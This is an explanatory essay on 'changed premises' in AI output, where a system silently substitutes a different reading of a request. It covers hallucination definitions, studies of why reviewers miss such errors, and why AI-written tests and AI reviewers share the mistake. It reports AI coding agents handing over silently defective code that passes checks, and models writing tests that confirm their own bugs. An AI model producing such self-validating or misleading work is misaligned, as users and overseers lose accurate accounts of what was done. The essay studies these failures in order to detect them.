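Rewording is an even weaker test for a premise that the user left open. If someone asks for orders sorted "by date" and means the delivery date, rewording the request as "arrange the orders chronologically" leaves the same gap. Mentioning delivery would fill the gap, but the added information would make it a different question. Richter and Papadakis's ten identical programs, all based on the wrong reading, are what one would expect from such a gap. But a model may also choose the order date on one attempt and the delivery date on the next, in which case semantic entropy could flag the difference.

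### One label or two?

Several researchers would call a changed premise a faithfulness hallucination. *HAD* (2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations, counts outputs as hallucinations if they perform the wrong type of task or miss a stated requirement. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) goes further and introduces the term "intent hallucination". It breaks a request down into a set of constraints. If a model responds as if one of them were missing or as if there were an extra one, the response contains an intent hallucination, whether or not its facts are accurate.

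This is close to the definition of a changed premise. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an article but doesn't include the article, and the model summarises one that it has invented. It has taken for granted that there was an article. In another, a user asks for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o lists Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues count this as an intent hallucination too. Since the answer mentions Magellan's birthplace, however, the user can see the problem, so it wouldn't count as a silent change. (Hao and colleagues also call the answer factually accurate, although Magellan died halfway round.)

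*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a claim, visible to the user, that is false in a "reference world", which may be a document, a database or the real world. To count hallucinations, one must specify that world, what the model could see of it and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose an agent has to click "Submit" on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports that it is clicking "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. If it understands the page but ignores the goal, it has instead failed to follow instructions. The distinction matters in practice because better documents help a model that lacks facts, but not one that has the facts and disregards the task.

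The boundary between a changed premise and a hallucination depends on the reference world, as the staffing forecast shows. Nothing in the forecast is false if the reference world is the firm's account records. But the brief defines a customer as a paying account, so if the reference world includes the brief, "10,000 customers" is a false claim and the forecast contains a hallucination. The definition of hallucination requires the evaluator to choose a reference world but doesn't settle which one.

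Three invented cases make it easier to compare the two positions.

An AI system writes a legal memo and cites a court decision that doesn't exist. Both sides call this a hallucination, and a search for the decision will normally expose it. If the argument depends on the decision, the citation also changes a premise, but calling it a changed premise doesn't make the error easier to find.

Suppose an AI writes a legal memo concluding that a contract is void because the parties signed it on different days. The user's country has no such rule, but the rest of the memo follows logically from it. If the AI states the rule in the memo, the statement is false, so it is a hallucination. It is also a changed premise, since the user wanted an analysis under the actual law. An invented rule is harder to check than a citation because it has no case name to search for. If the AI applies the rule without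 stating it, someone checking sentence by sentence may find only the conclusion to question. Liu, Gangal and colleagues let the evaluator decide how to extract claims from a text, so the unstated rule counts as a hallucination only if the evaluator writes it out as a claim.

A homeowner about to travel for three months asks for a summary of her insurance policy. The summary correctly lists burst pipes as an insured risk and gives the payment limit and the deadline for claims, but it omits a clause that suspends cover for burst pipes when the house has been empty for 30 days. Maynez and colleagues' definition doesn't count this omission because it concerns only text that is in the summary. Hao and colleagues' definition would apply if she had asked for the exceptions, but it is less clear whether it would if she had only asked for "a summary". Verifying the summary's sentences won't reveal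 the error. A reader has to search the policy for what is missing, and it helps to know about the trip.

The broad label is reasonable when an output contradicts something the user wrote. It fits less well when the user left a gap, because the output then has no instruction to contradict. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, offer a test that covers gaps. An output is free of hallucination if a well-informed person in the user's situation could draw every proposition in it from reliable sources. When one request fits several situations, the safe output contains only what holds in all of them. If the staffing brief hadn't defined "customer", "12 workers" would be safe only if the firm meant all accounts, while "more than ten workers" would be safe either way. By this standard, a wrongly filled gap can be a hallucination. The insurance summary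 isn't one, because Floridi and colleagues explicitly allow a sound output to be incomplete.

The stronger argument for using two labels is practical. Someone who hears "hallucination" is likely to look up names, numbers and citations. That is the right check for an invented court decision but useless for the insurance summary. Using the word only for false or unsupported content makes it clearer which check to run, though an invented axiom needs both.

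### What hallucination scores count

Most hallucination tests ask questions with a known answer. HalluLens, for example, has one test with short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia and another with questions that need longer answers. A third asks about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, which the model should decline to describe. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, without being any more knowledgeable.

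A low score on such a test therefore shows that a model usually knows the answer or admits that it doesn't. It doesn't measure whether the model changes premises, and a model with a perfect result could still count 10,000 accounts as customers. The test fixes the premises in advance, since each question has one intended reading, there is no brief to misread, and the task ends with the answer.

The scores of hallucination detectors also need careful interpretation, because a detector can appear effective partly by flagging answers in which the model has already expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave such answers the highest average hallucination score, 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions.

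Hao and colleagues' Constraint Score comes closer to measuring changed premises. A language model splits the request into constraints and judges whether the response meets each one. The score is the weight of the constraints met, divided by the total weight and multiplied by ten. Hao and colleagues report that it matches human judgement better than simply asking a model to grade the response.

However, the weights depend on the type of constraint. Place, time, subject and action count as mandatory, while qualifiers and quantities belong to a lower category. A constraint's type is a poor guide to how much the rest of the response depends on it. If a response misses one of ten equally weighted constraints, it scores 9, which Hao and colleagues interpret as strong adherence, even if the missing constraint is the definition of "customer". The method also extracts its constraints from the request,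 so it can't recover an intention that the user never wrote down.

### When better accuracy misleads

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a working paper on AI regulation, argue that the focus on factual accuracy can itself cause harm. They note that data protection authorities, including those in the UK and Sweden, treat accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination, and that AI companies advertise it. But a model can combine accurate fragments into a misleading whole. *Beyond Accuracy* calls such outputs "not inaccurate" because they contain no factual error to challenge. People who see a high accuracy figure may also trust individual answers more and check fewer of them. Li, Yi and Chen call this the accuracy paradox.

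Suppose an AI tool gets ten answers in 100 wrong, and an office checks 90% of the answers and catches every error it checks. One wrong answer in 100 gets through. A better version gets two in 100 wrong, but the office now checks 20% of the answers, so 1.6 wrong answers in 100 get through. If the office still checked at least half, the better version would let through no more errors than the old one. The paradox is therefore possible but not inevitable. Li, Yi and Chen support it with argument and other people's studies, and did not measure it themselves.

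Their argument that an output can mislead as a whole seems stronger. The insurance summary contains no factual errors, so fixing errors would not correct it. But they use "hallucination" so broadly that it covers flattery, oversimplification and giving worse answers to badly spelled questions. These faults have different causes and need different checks, so a single label for all of them doesn't help a reviewer much.

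*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds in which people evaluated answers from several AI models. Over the rounds, the researchers saw errors shift from wrong facts and unstable reasoning towards distortions of meaning hidden by fluent language, tidy structure and plausible citations. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers deliberately changed the tasks and scoring forms between rounds, so it's hard to tell what caused the shift. A distortion of meaning is also broader than a changed premise. Still, the result suggests that people can judge an answer carefully by several criteria and miss that it means the wrong thing.

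### When a hallucination is just as hard to spot

Hallucinations can also be hard to catch. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a 2026 book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, a reporter who covered AI had lost their job for publishing quotations that an AI system had made up. Both writers knew the subject well. Quotations are also harder to check than dates, because when one supposedly comes from a private conversation, there may be no record of it and someone has to ask the speaker.

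Shao adds that fact-checkers struggle even with fake citations, which sound easy to disprove, because there is so much material and it is costly to go through. Some changed premises are much easier to find, such as the travel costs missing from the €5,000 trip plan.

Vague requests make both hallucinations and changed premises more likely. Shao notes that unclear or conflicting prompts can increase the chance of hallucinated content. Such prompts also leave more premises for the model to choose. If a manager asks for "the usual figures for the Leeds office", an AI system might invent a number or give a correct number for the wrong quarter. Checking the Leeds records would expose the invented number but not the wrong quarter, because only the manager knows which quarter was meant.

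## Why people miss it

At the staffing firm, a finance colleague checked the sums and approved 12 salaries. One look at the brief would have exposed the error, and the colleague was neither lazy nor bad at arithmetic. There is a general argument that people will tend to miss errors like this one:

1. People decide how hard to look at a piece of work from visible cues, such as error messages, passed tests, clear writing and how well the system did last time.
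2. A changed premise leaves those cues as they were.
3. Ordinary checking tests the statements in the work and not what those statements rest on.
4. A changed premise therefore gets past people more often than a visible failure, meaning an error that the user sees without searching for it, such as a failed test.

The most relevant experiments measure silent defects in code, not changed premises. The rest of the evidence comes from psychology, and some of it is much older than today's AI.

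### Deciding how hard to look

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without much checking. One said they didn't go through a coding agent's work "unless it is not working". Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A third had started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. These are the memories of 12 people, eight of them students, but they fit what experiments have found.

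A font that is hard to read can make people more likely to notice a false premise. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The question has no answer, because in the Bible Noah built the ark. In a clear font, 15 of 17 students answered "two". In a grey, script-like font, 8 of 15 did. In a second experiment, with 60 students and another misleading question, 47% missed the error in the clear font and 23% in the difficult one. But in the first experiment the difficult font also lowered the share who correctly answered an ordinary question about Switzerland, from 88% to 53%. It made people distrust their first thought, whether or not that thought was right, rather than read better in general. The samples are small, but if the effect holds, readers of AI output would rarely get this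 prompt to slow down, because AI systems write clearly almost all the time.

Another cue is past reliability. Researchers call it "automation complacency" when someone monitors an automated system too little and misses a failure as a result. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices do this, and highly reliable systems make it more likely. In one of the experiments it cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says clinicians are least likely to catch a decision system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. Li, Yi and Chen's accuracy paradox depends on this tendency to monitor reliable systems less closely.

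Much of the research on complacency concerns people, such as pilots, who watch instruments for a rare fault that they can see if they are paying attention. The changed premise in the staffing forecast doesn't look odd even to someone who reads every line attentively. Complacency can therefore explain why people check AI work less, but not why they miss this kind of error when they check carefully.

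People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%. This happens mostly because people want more evidence before they report a target, though they can still tell targets from other objects about as well as before. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with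 feedback, which also caused more false alarms.

If the same holds for AI work, reviewers could miss a growing share of changed premises as models improve and the errors become rarer. But it may not, because a changed premise has no typical appearance, unlike the knives a baggage screener looks for. Also, in several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI work seldom learn this about silent errors. Seeing one output after another apparently succeed may have a similar influence, but the screening studies can't show whether it does. *Memory and the Moses illusion* offers closer evidence, since people in that study caught more of the errors hidden in questions when such errors were more common.

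People may go by the stakes as well as by surface cues. Several interviewees said they check important work more carefully, but wanting to look harder may not help much. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 613 students 40 trivia questions, half of them misleading in the same way as the Moses question. Students could mark any question as unanswerable. Some gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 misleading questions, compared with 8.9 for students with no money at stake. The students with money at stake didn't get more answers right overall but chose "don't know" more often, so the money mainly made them more cautious.

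### When nothing looks wrong

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently defective in two and visibly defective in two. The correct code and the silently defective code passed the automatic checks. The visibly defective code failed them, and a comment pointed out the problem.

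The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reopen the task brief at any time, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

The researchers have results for 71 of the 72 silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher after a success than after a miss, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

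The participants also wore smart glasses and a watch, but neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably predicted when someone would miss a defect. Allowing for the time each task took, people typed and moved the mouse about as much with silently defective code as with correct code, as one would expect if the defect gave them no reason to behave differently. When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8, although that includes repair time.

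People had some idea of how carefully they had checked. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on defects they fixed and 3.49 on those they missed. But they did not know whether they had checked enough.

Professional programmers can be just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart, but not well. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to wrongly accept an incorrect assertion and 123 to correctly reject one.

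The most lopsided case involved a function that had to list the values two lists share, each once. One assertion wrongly required repeated values to be kept, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it would have failed the right answer, 1, and passed 1, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function recognised it as correct. Kaufman and colleagues studied logical errors in general, but this one amounts to dropping the requirement that each value appear once.

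Even when readers don't notice an error, it can leave a cue in the form of a faint doubt. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) reports three experiments in which people gave a first answer to Moses-type questions under time pressure while a second task occupied their memory. Some spotted the problem immediately. Those who fell for a misleading question were less confident, even in this first answer, than they were about ordinary questions.

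But that doubt depends on knowledge the reader already has. People hesitate over Moses because they know about Noah. The manager who wrote the staffing brief might hesitate over 10,000 customers, but the finance colleague never learned how the firm counts customers and so has no reason to. If the participants in the programming experiments felt a similar doubt, it was too weak to show clearly in their confidence ratings.

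### Checks that could not have found the error

In 65 of the 71 cases in the coding-agent experiment, participants did more than run the required checks, so failing to check was not the main problem. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case to the point where it ended.

| Where the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| They made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
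| They tested a requirement, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| They fixed the defect | 28 |

One of the tasks shows why a generic check reveals so little. The program had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancellations. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Even a more targeted test, using a cancelled charge, would miss it because the code handles cancellations correctly. Testing a refund would expose the defect. If a member pays $30 and gets $30 back, the total should be zero, but the code returns $30. Reading the code closely would also work.

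One participant said they had run the tests and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example for a different task didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, which the brief required. They wrote a test for this, and the program failed it.

These cases also count against the claim that ordinary checking ignores the premises of the work. In 40 of the 71 cases, participants tested something specific to the task's requirements, and 26 of those cases ended with a repair. Only two of the other 31 did. This gap doesn't prove that the tests led to the repairs, because better programmers may have been more likely both to choose good tests and to make good repairs. Still, it suggests that people can drop the habit of generic checking. Generic checking also doesn't explain every miss, because in nine of the 43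 missed cases the participant had already produced evidence of the defect.

Research on the Moses question helps to explain the habit. T. D. Erickson and M. E. Mattson introduced the question in 1981, and Speckmann and Unkelbach recount their experiments. The participants knew the story of Noah and had been warned that some questions might be faulty, but they still gave the usual answer to 52.3% of the misleading questions. When the researchers turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true, the error rate fell to 26.5%.

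*The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies* proposes that people miss the error because they examine what a sentence presupposes less closely than what it states. The Moses question presupposes that Moses took the animals and asks only how many there were. The staffing forecast likewise presupposes that there are 10,000 customers and asks the reader to consider how many workers the firm needs. The evidence from 1981 doesn't isolate the effect of presupposition, because the statement also moved the name "Moses" to the front, where people may notice it more.

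The swap also has to be plausible. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, nobody was fooled. Moses and Noah are both biblical leaders, and psychologists think people accept a rough match between what they read and what they remember. AI systems that change a premise tend to make similarly close swaps, such as replacing customers with accounts or the delivery date with the order date. If the forecast had used the number of support tickets as the number of customers, someone would probably have objected.

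People can fall for the illusion even when they know the correct name. In another of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, 200 Americans answered questions online and then took a test of whether they knew the correct names. They fell for 52% of the misleading questions, counting only those where they knew the correct name.

The result from trivia questions doesn't apply directly to AI work. Trivia questions take seconds, and the participants had nothing to consult. A reviewer can reopen the brief, which should make the error easier to find. But the participants already knew the right answer, while a reviewer may never have known the right premise.

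Checking the work against each requirement in turn seems to help. Kaufman and colleagues listened to ten more programmers think aloud. People generally judged assertions most accurately when they could compare them with the function's description clause by clause. One programmer immediately noticed that an assertion omitted the requirement that all inputs be whole numbers.

Written explanations didn't help on average, and incomplete ones could do harm. When a comment left out one of an assertion's conditions, the programmers judged the assertion less accurately than when the comment was complete, yet they were more confident than when there was no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). AI agents usually finish with a summary of their work, and a summary that leaves out a condition might mislead its reader in the same way.

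### Starting from the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before they have thought about the question themselves. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people who worked alone with people who had AI help. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether a statement was true, whether an AI system was being deceptive or whether a plan was safe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

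One kind of help was three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. The other kind came from Google's Gemini, which divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. On questions that Gemini got wrong, groups were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with it.

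Overall accuracy hardly changed, because groups with help did better on questions the model got right. It was 62.5% for groups working alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would see little change, even though it was losing about two-fifths of the cases in which people could have corrected the model.

People who had help from Sonnet often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. Sometimes the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong but one of the other two was correct. Among people who then picked one of the three, only 11% chose the correct one in a set of questions about lying, and 16% in a set about which reply a person in a conversation had preferred. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's ranking, so the written justifications may have persuaded people.

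The groups in these comparisons may have differed in other ways, because the researchers recruited people for each condition separately and can't show that they assigned them at random. The people who worked alone never saw the model's answer, so the 36.7% figure measures how often people are right where the model is wrong, which isn't quite the same as how often they catch an error in finished work. The errors studied were also wrong answers rather than changed premises.

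The result may still apply to changed premises. Someone who calculates the staffing forecast from the brief has to decide who counts as a customer and will probably use the brief's definition, but someone who starts from the AI system's table can check all of it without making that decision. The finance colleague would have caught the error by doing the calculation independently, though that would have reduced the benefit of using the AI system.

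### How a visible failure compares

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants "readily identified" the visible failures, but they give no detection rate to compare with the 39% for silent defects. Such a rate would be almost meaningless, because participants couldn't hand in their code until it passed the checks, and the comment described what was wrong. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that silent defects get through more often, but it doesn't measure how much more often. Part of the reason is that a failed check stops the work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Many software teams also use tests to block changes that fail them.

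A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success might have been enough to restore their trust. But those 11 cases come from six people, and two more repairs would have tripled the rate. The two groups also had partly different tasks, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. They call the result suggestive, which seems right. Overall, participants fixed roughly four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that half of the session.

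Telling people what they had missed seems to have had a larger effect. Halfway through the session, participants saw the results for their first three programs. They had fixed 27.8% of the silent defects before that, and they fixed 51.4% afterwards. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both halves (about 92% of cases in the first and 91% in the second), but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may account for some of this improvement, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, people may not learn that a result they approved was wrong until months later, if at all.

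### Differences between tasks and people

The average of 39% hides large differences between the six tasks.

| Task | The silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Treated back-to-back classes as overlapping | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Treated a member's second class as a duplicate check-in | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
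| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the final step | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues didn't sort these defects by type, but most could count as changed premises, because the code uses a different meaning of "overlapping", "duplicate" or "current" than the brief does. The tags defect looks more like a slip, since the code first merged the tags correctly.

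39% is not a reliable estimate of how often people catch silent defects, because the range is so wide that a different set of six tasks could easily have given 20% or 60%. The range shows that the argument leaves out an important factor, how easily people think of the right test, but it doesn't refute the argument. The brief for the billing task mentions refunds, so testing one is an obvious idea. To find the defect in the class times, participants had to think of a class that starts at the exact minute another ends. They spent longer on the class times than on the billing (an average of 8.7 minutes versus 6.1), so more effort wouldn't necessarily have helped.

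Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and colleagues had more participants, but found no sign that programming experience or skill in Python predicted who would judge assertions correctly.

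Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both fields. Some questions contained an error, such as one that asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. Expertise therefore probably reduces the problem without removing it. It may help less with a changed premise, because a reviewer can know the field without knowing what a particular user wanted.

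Dissanayake and colleagues accept that planted defects in short exercises are a poor model of real work, and it is hard to say whether real reviewers would do better or worse. Some would have more at stake than the participant who said the tasks "felt low stakes", but real projects are also larger, and their requirements are rarely all on one page that the reviewer can reopen. In the experiment, half of the programs that passed the checks at the first attempt were defective, whereas Yao and colleagues found a violated requirement in a third of passing attempts. If people are less watchful when errors are rare, a reviewer whose AI system makes such errors less often could miss a larger share of them.

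Real users know what they meant, which is one advantage over the participants, who were working from someone else's brief. Anyone the user passes the result to doesn't have that advantage.

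## Why tests and AI reviewers miss it

Every check compares the work with some idea of what the work should be, and that idea can contain the same mistake. Automated checks can therefore miss a changed premise, even though a computer can run hundreds of tests in a second and an AI reviewer doesn't tire partway through a long document. This limits how much automation can help if people miss changed premises because they tire or trust too easily.

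### Tests that share the mistake

Suppose a tool-hire shop charges for each day a customer has a drill, including the day they collect it and the day they return it. The owner asks an AI system for the billing code and a test. The rule is in the first line below, and the test is in the last.

```python
# Charge for each day from first to last, including the last
def days_charged(first, last):
    return last - first
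assert days_charged(1, 5) == 4
```

A customer who keeps the drill from the 1st to the 5th has it on five days, so the answer should be 5. The test passes anyway:

1. The AI system assumes that the last day is free.
2. It writes code on that assumption, and the code returns 5 − 1 = 4.
3. The test needs an expected result, so the system works one out on the same assumption and also gets 4.
4. The computer compares 4 with 4.

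The computer ignores the first line, which is a comment for human readers. More tests of this kind wouldn't help, because a hire from the 10th to the 20th would give 10 on both sides. A coverage report, which shows how much of the code the tests run, wouldn't help either, since this one test already runs all of it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) makes a similar point about real bugs, warning that coverage measured on buggy code may be a poor guide to whether the tests will find the bug. But someone who counted the days on a calendar would expect 5, and their test would fail.

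In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much the source of a test's expected result matters. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, write programs for standard exercises, and kept faulty programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation, from the task description alone.

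Models given the code mostly didn't use the description. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points. Telling the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests didn't close the gap either. The tests based on code often ran an input on which the program went wrong, but their expected results were wrong.

These faults were of every kind, not only changed premises. Even the better method missed three-quarters of them, which isn't surprising because the researchers had picked them for their difficulty.

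Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used real bugs from Java projects, and one of them is very close to a changed premise. A function was supposed to report whether two pieces of text are the same, regardless of which kind of Java container holds them. The buggy version reported that "abc" in one kind of container was different from "abc" in another. A model that saw this code took its definition of "equal" from the bug and wrote a test that required the two to be different.

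Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the corrected code. Across 318 functions and 11 models, 3.84% of tests written from buggy code were misguided, compared with 0.46% of those written from corrected code. Tests written from buggy code were also less likely to expose the bug (2.98% versus 8.51%). Models that wrote a larger share of bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

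Still, about 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the corrected code. Most tests that miss a bug use inputs on which both versions give the same answer, so more varied inputs might find it. They wouldn't help with the tool-hire code, because it undercharges every customer by one day and every test treats the undercharged amount as correct.

### Collecting known errors

An AI reviewer can read the rule about the last day, so it could in principle flag the premise itself. Finding out whether it does requires testing it on errors that someone has already identified.

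*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled five early collections of this kind: one each for mathematics, medicine, science and coding, and a fifth combining law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The aim was to test whether a reviewer who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw or rejected it for a bad reason. For mathematics, a model corrupted experts' solutions and recorded the step it had changed, and the researchers checked and revised the results. For science, experts rewrote most of the model's flawed drafts to make the errors subtler. For coding, the researchers kept bugs that GPT-4 had planted and then failed to recognise.

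Annotating the errors was slow, with doctors spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. On 97 of 319 questions, neither of the two doctors chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable. Marking the first wrong step works better when a step is wrong by itself than in a case like the staffing forecast, where the first row is wrong only in relation to the brief.

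Later collections used whole research papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 pairs of a paper and an error that invalidates one of its claims. The best model, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of the errors. *SciReview*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, uses conceptual errors planted by experts. These errors look plausible in context but have serious consequences, and a reviewer can't settle them by looking something up. A changed definition would meet these criteria, but so would many other errors.

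### One hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review services. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were all deletions.

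Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to find, and making them harder required deleting text as well as altering it. This is probably because an altered sentence may conflict with another sentence in the paper, while noticing a deletion requires the reviewer to know what should have been there. Litvak mentions earlier research in which models struggled to identify deletions even when they had both versions of the text.

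Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error must have been right, since the papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked them. An AI judge matched the comments to the planted errors and Litvak spot-checked a few, so small differences between systems mean little.

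The errors cover 62 types of research flaw. Litvak didn't sort them by whether they changed a premise, so the 71 and the 93 aren't detection rates for changed premises. Three of the deletions that Litvak describes do concern what a paper takes as given:

- One removed the sentence explaining how the study calculated its main outcome. Every later result depends on that definition, and the reader now has to guess it.
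- Another removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, requires.
- The third removed the statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting every measure and exclusion.

No system objected to the third, and Litvak gives no separate results for the other two. A paper's conclusion can depend on the missing statement. If a team tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the paper reports only the "successful" outcome, it looks the same as a paper from a team that tested a single outcome. After the deletion, the reader assumes that the team reported everything, though the paper doesn't say so. The deletion therefore removes a premise more than it replaces one, and the benchmark's clearest failure involves a removed premise.

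### Falsified definitions

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) studied errors closer to a changed premise. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, deleting a phrase in 2,678 and replacing words with related ones in 1,940, such as "terms" with "relation". They then showed models the true and false versions separately and asked whether each was correct.

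| Model | Rejected after a deletion | Rejected after a replacement | Rejected although correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6% | 95.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 87.2% | 96.0% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.4% | 83.2% | 25.4% |

Every model except Opus scored well in the first two columns, but the last column shows that their rejections were less reliable than Opus's. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest detection rate because it rejected almost everything. Only 53% of the definitions it rejected were false, in a set where half were. Opus missed the most errors, but 71% of the definitions it rejected were false.

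All six models did worse on deletions than on replacements, and of the 69 false definitions that every model accepted, 62 were deletions. The models' explanations suggest that this is partly because they fill in the missing information themselves. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrote that the spare starts when the primary element fails, then approved the definition with the phrase missing. Opus did the same with a definition of demand paging, a way of managing a computer's memory. The definition no longer stated where the data goes, but Opus wrote that it goes into main memory and accepted the definition.

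In such cases the model already had the right premise and read it into the text. That's helpful in conversation but harmful in a review, because the next reader gets only the text. A programmer who doesn't know the term could build a system that starts the spare when any part fails.

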